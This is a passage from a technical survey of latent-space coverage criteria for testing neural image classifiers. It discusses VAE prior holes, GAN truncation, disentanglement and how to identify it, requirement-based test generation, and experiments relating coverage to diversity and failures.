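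More recent work reshapes the prior itself. In *Learning Energy-based Variational Latent Prior for VAEs*, Dutta, Amballa and colleagues (2025) multiply the Gaussian by a learned weighting and train a sampler to draw from the result. Their best version cut the distance from 19.3 to 8.1 for digits and from 108.6 to 76.4 for CIFAR-10. Their comparison shows almost no benefit from the two-stage method, but they took those scores from an earlier paper, so the disagreement with Dai and Wipf may reflect different networks. *VAMP-Diff* (2026), a model of pulse signals, builds its prior from the clouds its encoder produces for a set of learned artificial inputs.

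After a two-stage repair, a tester should make equal-probability cuts along the coordinates of u, because those are the Gaussian ones. Diffusion models need no such repair. *Demystifying Variational Diffusion Models* (2024) explains that their noising process makes the aggregate posterior equal to the prior by construction. However, dividing that noise along its coordinates produces cells that are useless for testing.

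A tester can check for holes by decoding one set of codes from real images and another sampled from the prior, then comparing the share of valid outputs from each. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (2026) uses this comparison for models that learn actions from demonstrations.

### How narrow codes distort equal intervals

Even in a latent space without holes, the encoder's means are less spread out than samples from the prior. Asperti and Trentin check their training with what they call the variance law, which says that the variance of the means plus the average variance the encoder outputs around each mean should equal 1. The sum was 0.957 for their CIFAR-10 models and ranged from 0.62 to 1.02 for their models of celebrity faces. They also warn that a distribution with the right mean and variance need not be Gaussian.

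Suppose that the law holds exactly and the means are Gaussian with variance 0.5. The outermost of 20 intervals starts at 1.645, which is now 1.645/√0.5 = 2.33 standard deviations from zero. Only 1% of images fall beyond it, instead of the intended 5%. The error multiplies when three dimensions are taken together:

| Variance of the means | Share in an outermost interval | Share in each interval next to zero | Images needed, on average, to hit one combination of three outermost intervals |
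|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 5% | 5% | 8,000 |
| 0.8 | 3.3% | 5.6% | 28,000 |
| 0.5 | 1% | 7.1% | 1 million |
| 0.2 | 0.012% | 11.1% | 600 billion |

The last column assumes independent dimensions. The bottom row is plausible because Asperti and Trentin treat a dimension as inactive only once its average cloud variance reaches 0.8, which leaves a variance of 0.2 for the means. Even if 10,000 real photographs matched the training data perfectly, they would leave most such corner combinations empty.

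Generated tests have the opposite problem. The tester can choose their codes from the outermost interval, but encoding the generated images may not give codes in that interval. For a linear decoder with Gaussian noise and a cloud variance of 0.5, the encoder maps the decoded image of a code z to a mean of z/2. Only codes beyond 3.29 return to the outermost interval, and they make up about 1% of the prior's draws from that interval.

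Byun and colleagues avoid the uneven filling by basing their cuts on data. Drawing a random code from each cloud also restores the missing variance, but it makes the coverage score change from one run to the next.

### Equal probability is not equal variety

Two cells with the same prior probability can contain very different amounts of variation. For example, if a latent dimension controls horizontal position, the decoder might move a shape by one pixel across one interval and by twenty pixels across the next, equally probable interval. Coverage still requires only one test from each interval.

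Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2022), in *MaGNET*, work out this stretching exactly for decoders built from common piecewise-linear units. Such a decoder divides its latent space into many regions and acts on each as a linear map plus a shift, G(z) = Az + b. It multiplies volumes in that region by √det(AᵀA), so, provided that the decoder never sends two codes to the same image, the density of generated images is

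$$p(x)=\frac{p(z)}{\sqrt{\det(A^\top A)}}$$

The decoder spreads the same probability over more images where it stretches space more. Even uniformly distributed codes would give uniformly distributed images only if the decoder stretched space equally everywhere.

Humayun and colleagues apply their correction to a trained generator by drawing many codes uniformly, computing the stretching factor at each, and resampling from these codes with probability proportional to that factor. About 250,000 initial codes were enough for StyleGAN2, a large face generator. The resampled faces varied more in age, background and accessories. When they applied the method to the generator's intermediate space, the share of female faces fell from 67% to 60%.

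A tester could use the same factors to give strongly stretched cells more tests. However, the factors measure change in pixels, and a shifted background can change more pixels than a pedestrian stepping into the road. Humayun and colleagues acknowledge that uniform samples need not be uniform in meaning. Resampling also cannot supply what the training data lacked. They trained a VAE on coloured figure 8s that were mostly cyan, and resampling evened out the colours except around red, where training examples had been scarce.

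The method also assumes that the generator has learned the true surface of images well. *On the Geometry of Deep Learning* (2024) lists testing that assumption as an open question. For one face generator, uniform sampling produced more images that were not celebrity faces, which exposed regions that ordinary sampling rarely reaches.

### Images between the classes

A single continuous decoder that produces separate classes must also produce some invalid images. As the code moves steadily from one that gives a 0 to one that gives a 1, the image changes without a jump, so it must leave the zeros before it reaches the ones. If no real digits lie between the two groups, the images in between are invalid. A Gaussian prior gives every open region of the latent space some probability, so random sampling will eventually produce such images.

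How often a draw lands between the two classes depends on how sharply the decoder can change. If images of the two classes differ by at least Δ, and the decoder changes an image by at most L per unit of latent distance, the band between the classes must be at least Δ/L wide. A steeper decoder can therefore make the band narrower but can't remove it. A flat band through the origin that is 0.1 wide holds 4% of all draws.

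Training tends to keep the probability of such regions low, and Humayun and colleagues note that their uniform sampling brings these regions back into the sample. Interval coverage can do the same, because it requires a test for a combination whether or not the decoder produces a recognisable digit there. A classifier's failure on a shape halfway between 0 and 1 may not be evidence of how it handles real digits.

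A generator that receives the class as a separate input does not have to interpolate between different digits. The same difficulty remains within a class, for example between sevens with and without a crossbar.

### Truncation

Truncation avoids many bad images by staying close to the middle of the latent space. In a style-based GAN, the tester takes the average w̄ of the intermediate codes and moves each code w towards it:

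$$w'=\bar w+\psi\,(w-\bar w),\qquad 0<\psi\le 1$$

At ψ = 1 the codes don't change. At ψ = 0.6 every code keeps 60% of its distance from the average, and as ψ approaches zero all codes approach the average.

*Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco, 2026) measures how this affects tests for image classifiers. The study used class-conditional StyleGAN2 generators for handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion MNIST) and CIFAR-10. For each starting code, the main method blends in the style of a rival class and searches for the smallest blend that changes the classifier's answer. Automatic similarity checks discard images that have changed too much. The search continues until it has 25 pairs of images, with the two images in each pair on opposite sides of the classifier's decision boundary. Two assessors, who saw only the images and their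 intended classes, then judged whether each altered image was still a valid example.

| Digits, setting | Valid out of 25 | Variety (LPIPS) | Starting codes used |
|---|---|---|---|
| No truncation | 11 (44%) | 0.194 | 504 |
| ψ = 0.9 | 12 (48%) | 0.224 | 518 |
| ψ = 0.8 | 16 (64%) | 0.215 | 461 |
| ψ = 0.7 | 14 (56%) | 0.190 | 549 |
| ψ = 0.6 | 20 (80%) | 0.152 | 455 |
| ψ = 0.5 | 17 (68%) | 0.143 | 448 |
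| Adaptive | 15 (60%) | 0.252 | 161 |

Variety here is the average LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look, over pairs of valid images. Between no truncation and ψ = 0.6, the share of valid images rose from 44% to 80% and variety fell by about a fifth.

These percentages are rough because each setting had only 25 images. The 95% confidence interval is about 27% to 63% for the first and 61% to 91% for the second. Picking the best of several settings also tends to overstate its advantage, and ψ = 0.6 beat ψ = 0.5 by just three images. Variety didn't fall steadily with truncation, and was higher at ψ = 0.9 and 0.8 than with no truncation. The other datasets show the same trend, but it is weaker. CIFAR-10 went from 13 valid images without truncation to 17 at ψ = 0.6, while clothing already had 23 and so had little room to improve.

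The adaptive setting lowers ψ for each starting code only as far as necessary. For digits, it found 15 valid failures from 161 starting codes, compared with 20 from 455 at a fixed ψ of 0.6, and its failures were the most varied. On CIFAR-10, it found 13 from 255 starting codes, compared with 17 from 158 at a fixed ψ of 0.6. Merabishvili and colleagues describe the human check as small and subjective, and limit their conclusions to StyleGAN-based generators.

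Moderate truncation looks worthwhile for a tester who wants failures that people will accept, but it weakens a claim about coverage. If a tester truncates standard Gaussian codes towards zero with ψ = 0.6, the share of codes in an outermost interval falls from 5% to 0.3%, and a combination of three outermost intervals turns up once in 35 million draws instead of once in 8,000. In nine dimensions, the same truncation shrinks any region to 1% of its former volume.

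The score stays at 100% despite this loss if the program picks a code in each cell, marks the cell as covered and then truncates the code. A code chosen at 1.645 reaches the decoder as 0.99, in a cell that other tests may already have covered. The tester should therefore count cells after truncation and report ψ with the score. The corrected probabilities have no formula in the intermediate space of a style-based GAN, so the tester has to estimate them from samples. Verifiers of runway-guidance networks restrict their generator's codes in a similar way, and their guarantees likewise apply only to the restricted range.

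All these calculations use only the prior, the trained generator, its training images and the tester's settings. They can disprove a coverage claim, for instance by showing that a cell supposed to receive 5% of the images receives 1%, but they can't establish how often a deployed camera will produce images in that cell. If someone scratches the camera's lens, the tested network's error rate may double, while every calculated length, interval and stretching factor stays the same.

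## Whether latent dimensions correspond to meaningful features

A requirement such as "recognise pedestrians at dusk" defines a class of images that people can name. A latent cell defines such a class only if its boundaries follow a recognisable property, such as rotation or lighting. If one latent dimension controls only the slant of a digit, each interval along it contains digits with a similar slant, and a developer who finds a failure there knows which images to collect. The developer learns much less from a failure if the dimension mixes slant with thickness.

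Researchers call a latent space disentangled if each underlying property of the data, or factor, has its own dimension. The term has no agreed formal definition, but the usual intuition is that changing one factor should change only one coordinate of the latent code (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018, *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*).

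### Penalties that encourage separate dimensions

Several variants of the VAE try to produce such codes by changing the KL penalty. Besides the mutual information, the averaged penalty contains the gap between the aggregate posterior and the prior, which itself splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z)\,\|\,p(z)\big)=\mathrm{KL}\Big(q(z)\,\Big\|\,\prod_j q(z_j)\Big)+\sum_j \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z_j)\,\|\,p(z_j)\big)$$

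The first part, the total correlation, is zero only if the dimensions of the aggregate posterior are statistically independent. The second compares each dimension separately with the prior.

- β-VAE multiplies the whole penalty by a number β greater than 1. This favours independent dimensions, but it also reduces the information in the codes, so reconstructions get worse.
- β-TCVAE gives extra weight only to the total correlation, which it estimates by sampling.
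- FactorVAE also penalises the total correlation, but estimates it with a discriminator trained to distinguish real codes from codes whose coordinates come from different images.

Dola and colleagues recommend VAEs of this kind for Input Distribution Coverage.

### Rotating the axes by 45 degrees

None of these penalties can guarantee meaningful axes. Locatello and colleagues proved that, for any prior with two or more independent continuous dimensions, infinitely many one-to-one transformations mix every coordinate with every other but leave the prior unchanged. Each transformation gives another generator that produces the same images with the same probabilities, so unlabelled images can't show which generator has the meaningful axes.

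Suppose that z₁ controls a digit's slant, z₂ controls its thickness, and both follow a standard Gaussian. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives new coordinates:

$$u_1=\frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad u_2=\frac{z_2-z_1}{\sqrt2}$$

Each new coordinate has variance ½ + ½ = 1, and their covariance is ½(1 − 1) = 0, so together they also follow a standard Gaussian. A new decoder that rotates u back to z and then applies the old decoder fits the data exactly as well as the old one.

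The cells, however, now contain different images. With cuts at −0.67, 0 and 0.67, the cell where both original coordinates exceed 0.67 contains thick digits that slant to the right. The cell where both new coordinates exceed 0.67 contains the digits for which

$$z_2-|z_1|>0.95$$

These are thick digits that may slant either way or stand upright. Each cell has a probability of 1/16 and counts as one class in the coverage score.

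A different prior would not solve the problem. If the coordinates were uniform, for example, one could convert each to a Gaussian, rotate them and convert them back to uniform coordinates.

The training loss of a VAE does favor some axes over others. The encoder's Gaussian clouds have a separate width in each dimension, but they cannot tilt. Suppose that the ideal cloud for an image has a width of 0.1 in slant and 0.5 in thickness. After the rotation, the ideal cloud is a tilted ellipse, which the encoder can't represent. With a linear decoder, the best untilted cloud adds about 0.96 to the loss for each image. If both widths are equal, the cloud is a circle and the rotation does not change the loss. A VAE therefore tends to separate factors that affect the image to different degrees, but its loss does not favor separating factors with equal effects.

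Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, tested this explanation by giving a β-VAE more flexible clouds that can tilt. They trained ten copies of each model on dSprites and on 3DShapes, a collection of rendered scenes with known factors:

| Dataset and measure | β-VAE | FactorVAE | β-TCVAE | β-VAE with flexible clouds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
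| dSprites, MIG | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| dSprites, DCI | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 3DShapes, MIG | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| 3DShapes, DCI | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.18 |

Both measures run from 0 to 1. For each factor, the mutual information gap (MIG) compares the two latent dimensions that carry the most information about it and measures the difference in how much they carry. DCI disentanglement measures the degree to which each dimension helps predict only one factor. The flexible clouds lowered every score, which supports the explanation. But even the standard models scored poorly on dSprites, despite its five known factors.

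### How much depends on the random seed

Locatello and colleagues showed in 2018 that disentanglement methods were unreliable. They trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods, six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds on each of seven simple datasets. On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. Two testers could therefore train the same VAE on the same images with different random seeds and get different test classes.

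The seed still matters in the newer results. Across the ten copies of the β-VAE, MIG on 3DShapes averages 0.23 with a standard deviation of 0.18.

Choosing the best copy is difficult without labels. Locatello and colleagues found no consistent relation between disentanglement and quantities a tester can compute from unlabelled images, such as reconstruction error. They also tried reusing settings that had worked before. When the dataset and the disentanglement measure stayed the same, the reused settings did at least as well as randomly chosen ones 80.7% of the time. When both could change, this fell to 54.9%, barely better than chance.

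They also found that stronger penalties generally made codes sampled from the clouds less correlated, but for most methods made the clouds' means more correlated. The exception was DIP-VAE-I, which penalises correlation between the means directly. Input Distribution Coverage records only the means, so a tester who chooses a heavily penalised VAE to get independent dimensions may end up with more correlated ones.

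The measures are also imperfect. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) reports that they do not always agree. In *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026), Joshi, Saulus and colleagues tested common measures on artificial codes and found that each fails in some ordinary setting. DCI gave a perfect score to codes that had lost nine of ten factors. The mean correlation coefficient rose to 0.97 for codes that mixed the factors, because the factors were correlated. R² was the most robust, but it can't distinguish rotated axes from the original ones. All three require the true factor values, which a tester has for dSprites but not for road photographs.

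### What can fix the axes

Extra information can rule out the rotated generators. The simplest kind is labels. If people measure the slant of a few hundred digits, training can require z₁ to match those measurements.

Paired examples need less work because nobody has to measure the properties, only know that most of them stayed the same within each pair. Two pictures of the same digit that differ only in thickness should have codes that differ in one coordinate, but on the rotated axes the codes differ in both coordinates.

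An auxiliary variable is something recorded with each image, such as when it was taken or which camera took it. If the factors are independent at each value of this variable, and their distributions change enough between values, only certain axes remain independent at every value.

The remaining option is to make assumptions about how factors produce images. Simon and colleagues assume that the factors change the pixels in mutually perpendicular directions. They prove that if the factors are also independent, and at most one of them is Gaussian, the axes are unique apart from their order and scale. The limit on Gaussian factors is necessary because if slant and thickness were independent Gauss
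factors with equally strong, perpendicular effects on the pixels, mixtures of the two at 45 degrees would have the same properties.

A second theorem allows the factors to be correlated, as long as every combination of their values can occur. Simon and colleagues trained 720 models on artificial data that met the assumptions. Only the models with the perpendicularity constraint largely recovered the factors. *Mechanistic Independence* (2025) proves related results from the structure of the generator, with few assumptions about how the factors are distributed. But a tester would already need to know the factors to check such assumptions for road photographs.

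A tester may settle for repeatable axes, even if they have no clear meaning. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, distinguish between learning the same codes in every training run and learning codes that match the true factors. They prove that, for a broad class of networks, codes from different training runs nearly agree up to a rotation if the decoder does not distort distances much. Independent component analysis, which looks for the axes along which the codes are least Gaussian, can then remove most of the remaining difference.

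Applied to an ordinary autoencoder, this method matched some of the best disentanglement results on artificial benchmarks. But it would find nothing in a VAE whose codes matched the Gaussian prior perfectly, because such codes have the same distribution in every direction. The match to the prior that makes a VAE's cells easy to calculate also hides the best directions for dividing them.

### Meaningful directions in trained generators

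Researchers can look for meaningful directions in an existing generator instead of training a model to have meaningful axes. In a GAN, they add a multiple of a direction n to a code w, giving w + αn, and see what changes in the image. *SCALEX* (2025) lists face attributes and pose among the properties that people have controlled this way.

A tester can turn such a direction into test classes by measuring how far each code lies along it. If the codes follow a standard Gaussian and n has length 1, these distances also follow a standard Gaussian, so the usual cuts still give equally probable intervals. But directions for different properties may not be perpendicular. If two of them meet at 60 degrees, the distances along them have a correlation of 0.5. With four intervals each, about 12% of codes fall in the top interval of both, but only 1.8% fall in the top interval of the first and the bottom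 interval of the second. Both figures would be 6.25% if the directions were perpendicular.

Diffusion models are harder to work with because they build an image over many steps. *Canonical Latent Representations in Conditional Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that researchers have found useful directions in the network's inner layers and in the noisy image. *Self-Attention Decomposition For Training Free Diffusion Editing* (2025) calculates directions from the weights of the network's attention layers, so it doesn't need a large sample of generated images. The method adapts an earlier one that works on the weights of GANs.

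*ELROND* (2026) starts with many images from the same prompt, traces the differences between them to a word in the prompt, and separates these differences into individual directions. *RankT2I* (2026) reports that its method finds varied, interpretable directions in diffusion models and FLUX without further training.

These methods are useful for editing images, but they don't yet supply a full set of test classes. Someone usually has to look at the edited images and name each direction. *RankT2I* notes that an automatic classifier can name the directions for one earlier method, but then the method finds only properties that the classifier knows. It also notes that in another method, NoiseCLR, a direction's effect depends on how far one moves along it and at which denoising step. The same direction and distance might therefore define different classes at different steps.

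### Whether coverage needs meaningful axes

Dola and colleagues accept that one feature may spread over several latent dimensions, or that several features may share one dimension. They argue that this doesn't matter for coverage because the cells fill the whole latent space, so some cell must contain any given feature value, however the VAE encodes it.

This is true of full cells, but in practice testers can achieve only t-way coverage, which considers t dimensions at a time. When t = 1, the tests can miss variation in a feature, as happens with the rotated digits. The four codes (−1, −1), (−0.3, −0.3), (0.3, 0.3) and (1, 1), written in the new coordinates, cover all four intervals of both dimensions, so the score is 100%. But slant is (u₁ − u₂)/√2, which is zero for all four codes, so every test shows an upright digit.

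The same thing can happen with larger t. Take the nine-dimensional digit VAE with 20 intervals per dimension and t = 3, and suppose that a feature depends on four dimensions:

$$f=\tfrac12\,(z_1+z_2+z_3+z_4)$$

Each three-way combination constrains at most three of these coordinates, which leaves the fourth free to keep f small. Even if three coordinates must exceed 1.645, setting them to 1.65 and the fourth to −3 gives f = 0.975. A test set could therefore reach 100% three-way coverage with f between −1 and 1 in every test. Under the prior, f lies outside that range for 32% of images.

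This would hardly ever happen with a real covering array, because its construction does not keep f small. If the 14,658 tests in the CIT4DNN array behaved like random draws, about 730 of them would fall in any interval of f that has a 5% probability.

Combinations of such features are a more realistic problem. Suppose a network fails only when three independent features, each spread over more than three dimensions, all lie in particular 5% intervals. Each test has a 1 in 8,000 chance of meeting this condition, so the array would contain about 1.8 such tests on average, with a 16% chance of containing none. If each feature had its own dimension, the array would certainly contain at least one. For features spread this widely, a covering array may do no better than the same number of random tests.

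If the VAE encodes a feature in at most t dimensions, tests with full coverage reach every box formed by those dimensions, and therefore any range of the feature wide enough to contain a whole box. The reply is correct for such features, but the coverage score does not show which features they are.

### Classes taken from requirements

Another approach starts with named properties and makes the generator follow them. *RBT4DNN* (Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues, 2025) takes each test class from the precondition of a written requirement and the oracle from its postcondition. One such requirement is that if a vehicle is within 10 metres, in front and in the same lane, the network shall not accelerate.

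The method first labels the training images with the terms in the requirements, such as "within 10 metres". It then fine-tunes FLUX, a large text-to-image model, on the images that satisfy one precondition, and uses the fine-tuned model to generate the tests. Prompting alone, without fine-tuning, produced driving images that looked plausible but showed cars driving the wrong way and changes in the camera's height.

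Mozumder and colleagues tested 19 requirements on handwritten digits, faces and driving scenes, then ran a smaller study of four requirements on animal photographs. For the 19 requirements, automatic classifiers judged that 91.9% of the generated images satisfied their preconditions. The average for driving was only 82.3%, with individual requirements ranging from 65% to 97%. Some of the apparent errors were the classifiers' mistakes. Of the four rejected images that Mozumder and colleagues looked at for the 65% requirement, at least three clearly satisfied it. On digits, one model fine-tuned for all the requirements followed them less well than separate models did.

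The tests revealed failures for 17 of the 19 requirements. One requirement was that the car decelerate at a red or yellow light. Many images that failed this test showed a red light far down the road, so the developer might add a maximum distance to the requirement instead of changing the network.

Another requirement was that the car should accelerate if its light was green and no vehicle was within 10 metres in front of it in its lane. Mozumder and colleagues inspected 30 failures, and every image contained a vehicle within 10 metres. The network was right not to accelerate, and the generated images did not match the text. The researchers suspected that the generator had not learned the distance accurately. When they removed training images with vehicles 16 to 25 metres ahead and fine-tuned the generator again, only one of 1,000 tests failed, and that image also violated the precondition.

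Mozumder and colleagues report false-positive rates below 11.5% as a share of all tests, not of failures. For the green-light requirement, the rate was 11.3%, even though every failure they inspected was false. They inspected only failures, so like Byun and Rayadurgam, they would have missed any false passes.

These classes, like the cells that Metzen and colleagues defined in words, include only the properties that someone wrote down. The driving images also limit what the results show, because they came from one town in a simulator. The fine-tuned generator was therefore learning to imitate the simulator, not a real camera.

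Mozumder and colleagues suggest adding latent coverage within each precondition. The text would fix the named properties, and covering the cells would vary everything else. FLUX's noise code is too large to divide into useful cells, so a tester would probably need to train a smaller VAE on the images that satisfy each precondition. For rare preconditions, there may be fewer than 300 such images.

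## Controlled experiments on whether latent coverage tracks diversity and faults

A coverage score helps a tester if test sets with higher scores contain more varied images, or expose more failures, than other test sets of the same size. The sizes must match because adding almost any images to a test set can raise its coverage, variety and number of failures together. Of the three main evaluations of latent coverage, only the earliest compared failures while controlling for size.

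### Invalid images and neuron coverage

Latent coverage was partly a response to a problem with neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that a test set activates. In *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (2021), Dola, Dwyer and Soffa ran three test-generation tools on eight networks that read handwritten digits or house numbers. They classed an image as invalid if a VAE assigned it a low probability. On average, 42% of the generated images were invalid, including all those from one tool, DeepConcolic.

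For one small digit network, the first 100 valid images from DeepXplore activated 69.2% of the neurons, and adding the first 100 invalid ones raised this to 80.8%. Across all the networks, tools and four neuron-based criteria, invalid images reached at least as much coverage as valid ones in 72% of comparisons. That figure is somewhat inflated because a third of the comparisons involve DeepConcolic, which had no valid images to compare. Without DeepConcolic, invalid images matched or exceeded the coverage of valid ones in 38 of 64 comparisons (59%). A VAE, rather than people, judged which images were valid, so some of the "invalid" images may be legible digits.

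Input Distribution Coverage filters out invalid images before it measures coverage. Dola, Dwyer and Soffa needed more than two hours to filter 10,000 digit images, while the other steps took about five seconds with their fastest VAE. CIT4DNN has no such filter, so invalid images can inflate its coverage.

### Choosing tests from a fixed pool

In 2021, Byun and colleagues compared Manifold Combination Coverage with neuron-based criteria on nine networks. They trained three kinds of network on each of three tasks: recognising handwritten digits (MNIST), recognising objects in small photographs (CIFAR-10) and predicting a steering angle from dashboard images (Udacity). Each task had a pool of test images harder than the training data. The digit and object pools each held about 90,000 images, many of them corrupted. The 55,262 driving images came from a separate collection made under different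 conditions.

To build a test set, they went through the pool in random order and kept an image only if it raised the coverage score, up to a limit of 10,000 images. They also built test sets at random, and by picking the images on which the tested network was most uncertain. The table shows the share of selected images on which one kind of network, ResNet-32, failed. The neuron-based column gives the highest score that any of those criteria reached on each task:

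| Task | Random | Manifold coverage, 6 intervals | Best neuron-based criterion | Most uncertain images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 11.0% | 7.6% | 26.6% | 40.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 11.2% | 11.6% | 17.8% | 43.3% |
| Udacity | 17.1% | 40.0% | 35.0% | 55.7% |

Manifold coverage found fewer failures than random selection on digits, about as many on objects, and more than twice as many on driving images. Results were much the same for the other two kinds of network. Byun and colleagues attribute the driving result to the difference between the pool and the training data, which favours criteria that select unfamiliar images. Recorded drives also tend to contain long runs of similar frames, and a criterion that keeps one image per cell discards most of those frames.

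Some of the neuron-based scores are hard to interpret. Plain neuron coverage scored as low as 0.1% on digits, although Byun and colleagues report that it found failures quickly at first and then ran out of images that raised coverage. Scores for such short test sets were probably divided by the full limit. That division is unlikely to explain the poor result of manifold coverage on digits, because five and six intervals gave almost identical scores even though six intervals create far more cells to fill.

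Picking uncertain images worked best on every task, and adding any coverage criterion reduced the number of failures found. But picking by uncertainty requires running the tested network on the whole pool, and it doesn't measure whether a test set is varied enough.

Byun and colleagues also measured how closely the mix of labels in each test set matched that of the training set, with 1 being a perfect match. On the driving task, random test sets scored 0.64, manifold coverage 0.76 to 0.81, and neuron-based criteria 0.65 to 0.76. On the other tasks the pool was already balanced, so random selection scored at least 0.98, leaving almost no room for improvement. The score is based on only one property, such as steering angle, and uses the training set as the ideal, so a test set could score 1 without containing any weather that was missing from the training images.

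In the last comparison, Byun and colleagues added 1,000 selected images to the training data and trained each network for another 20 epochs. The smallest digit network reached 98.8% accuracy with manifold coverage and 99.0% with random selection. The smallest CIFAR-10 network reached 93.7% with every criterion. Manifold coverage did slightly worse than the neuron-based criteria on average, and no criterion was consistently best.

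### Adding new features or just more images

In 2023, Dola, Dwyer and Soffa tested Input Distribution Coverage on dSprites, a dataset whose true features are known. They started with a test set that showed only some values of a feature, such as the two smallest sizes. They then compared adding images with a new value to adding about nine times as many images with the old values.

For images with two sizes of shape, median three-way coverage was 60.6%. Adding about 12,300 images of a third size raised it to 70.9%, while adding about 221,000 more images of the first two sizes raised it only to 63.2%. Before coverage levelled off, adding new values raised it more than adding images with existing values in 585 of 750 comparisons. The result held for three VAE designs, each trained ten times, and is the best evidence that latent coverage responds to variety and not only to the number of images.

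Rotation was the exception. A square looks the same after every quarter turn and an ellipse after every half turn, so many of the added rotations produced pictures that were already in the test set. Dola, Dwyer and Soffa suggest that this explains the result. If so, the score correctly did not count rotations that differed in the dataset's description but produced identical pictures.

They also compared coverage with mutation testing, in which developers deliberately introduce faults into a network's training and count how many of the faulty networks a test set detects. They split the MNIST test set into digits that lean left and digits that lean right:

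| Test set | Faulty networks detected | Three-way latent coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning digits | 100% | 36.3% |
| Right-leaning digits | 93.3% | 32.8% |
| All digits | 100% | 59.3% |

Leaving out half of the digits barely changed the mutation testing results but sharply reduced latent coverage. However, each half also contains fewer images than the full set, which would lower coverage even without any loss of variety. A comparison with a random subset of the same size would have separated the two effects.

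In a further experiment, Dola, Dwyer and Soffa repeatedly added 1,000 images made by a different method. Latent coverage rose by more than 1% in 20 of 25 cases. Strong neuron activation coverage, which is based on unusually high neuron values, rose that much in only 6. But the researchers had chosen 20 intervals to leave room for coverage to rise, and the overall difference between the two criteria was not statistically significant.

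### Why the correlation with failures was almost perfect

Dola, Dwyer and Soffa tested whether coverage predicts failures by building sequences of 20 test sets. The first set in each sequence contained every test image whose code fell in the first interval of one latent dimension. Each later set added the images from the next interval, until the last contained the whole test set. The rank correlation between coverage and the number of failures was 0.99 to 1 for digits, clothing and CIFAR-10, and 1 for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

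This result follows almost entirely from the design. Each test set contains all the earlier ones, so neither coverage nor the number of failures can fall along the sequence. Rank correlation depends only on the order of the values, so any two quantities that rise at every step have a correlation of 1. The experiment does show that failures occur throughout each latent dimension, since their number kept rising. But the number of images also rose at every step, so the experiment can't show that coverage predicts failures better than a count of the images.

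Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, list three properties a coverage score should have: adding tests never lowers it, the order of the tests doesn't matter, and it has a known maximum. They show that a newer neuron-based criterion lacks these properties. For example, if a neuron takes the values 10 and −10 on two tests, its variance is 100, but adding tests with values 5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5. Latent interval coverage has all three properties. But a score that can't fall will rise with the number of failures simply because the test set grows. Kim and colleagues repeat the reported correlation in their background section without retesting it, and warn against equating coverage with diversity.

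Tests of ordinary software offer a comparison in which the correlation is less automatic. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) examined randomly selected test suites written by language models. The share of program statements they ran and the share of real bugs they detected had a correlation of 0.37 or 0.47, depending on how the results were combined.

*Latent Space Class Dispersion* (Vekariya, Golagha and colleagues, 2025) reports a correlation of 0.87 between mutation scores and a different latent measure, the average distance of images from the centre of their true class in the tested network's last hidden layer. The study used 129 faulty networks trained on digits, house numbers and traffic signs. It does not replicate the earlier result, because the latent space belongs to the tested network and not to a generative model. The measure also rises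 when the network places images far from their true class, as it often does when it misclassifies them, so part of the link with faults follows from how the measure is defined.

*Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, a 2025 review of 89 papers, still lists the relationship between structural coverage and the goals of testing as an open problem.

### The same images with a different autoencoder

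Latent coverage also depends on the VAE used to measure it. Dola, Dwyer and Soffa measured the same random test sets of 1,000 to 10,000 images with four VAEs. Coverage grew similarly with all four, but the two-stage VAEs consistently gave the highest scores and the β-TCVAEs generally the lowest.

The two-stage VAEs produced codes closer to the Gaussian prior, and such codes fill equal-probability intervals more evenly. On CIFAR-10, a measure of the mismatch between codes and prior was 0.016 for the two-stage VAE and 0.126 for one of the β-TCVAEs. Dola, Dwyer and Soffa recommend choosing the VAE with the smallest mismatch. This is sensible, but a developer could still raise the coverage score from one release to the next by retraining the VAE without adding any tests, so comparisons are meaningful only if the VAE stays fixed.

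### CIT4DNN against random sampling and search

*Generating Diverse and Rare Inputs for Neural Networks* (Dola, McDaniel and colleagues, 2024) tested CIT4DNN on handwritten digits, clothing, house numbers, runway images (TaxiNet) and simulated driving (Udacity). CIT4DNN took 15 seconds to cover all three-way combinations for digits in the central 99% of the prior, while random sampling took 137 seconds.

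CIT4DNN's advantage over random sampling was much larger for rare codes. The rarest shell in the study lies between the 99.99% and 99.9999% probability levels, so only about 1 in 10,000 random codes falls in it. Random sampling drew 1.5 billion codes in an hour, and the 158,000 that fell in the shell covered 88% of the combinations. CIT4DNN covered all the combinations with 16,073 tests in 74 seconds.

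These comparisons show that CIT4DNN reaches its own coverage target efficiently. Dola, McDaniel and colleagues compared it with random sampling only on coverage and efficiency, not on failures found, so an equal number of random codes from the central 99% might have exposed just as many failures.

One experiment compared the number of failures found by CIT4DNN and by SINVAD, which searches the latent space for images that cause them. CIT4DNN took less than 15 minutes, while SINVAD ran for its full five hours on each dataset. In the central region of the latent space, CIT4DNN found more failures on two of the three datasets. On the third, digits, SINVAD initially led by 842 failures to 671. CIT4DNN then rearranged the columns of its array to make a second batch of tests, which brought its total to 1,339 in 50 seconds. In a rare shell, CIT4DNN found more than fifty times as many failures as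 SINVAD, but SINVAD cannot target such a shell.

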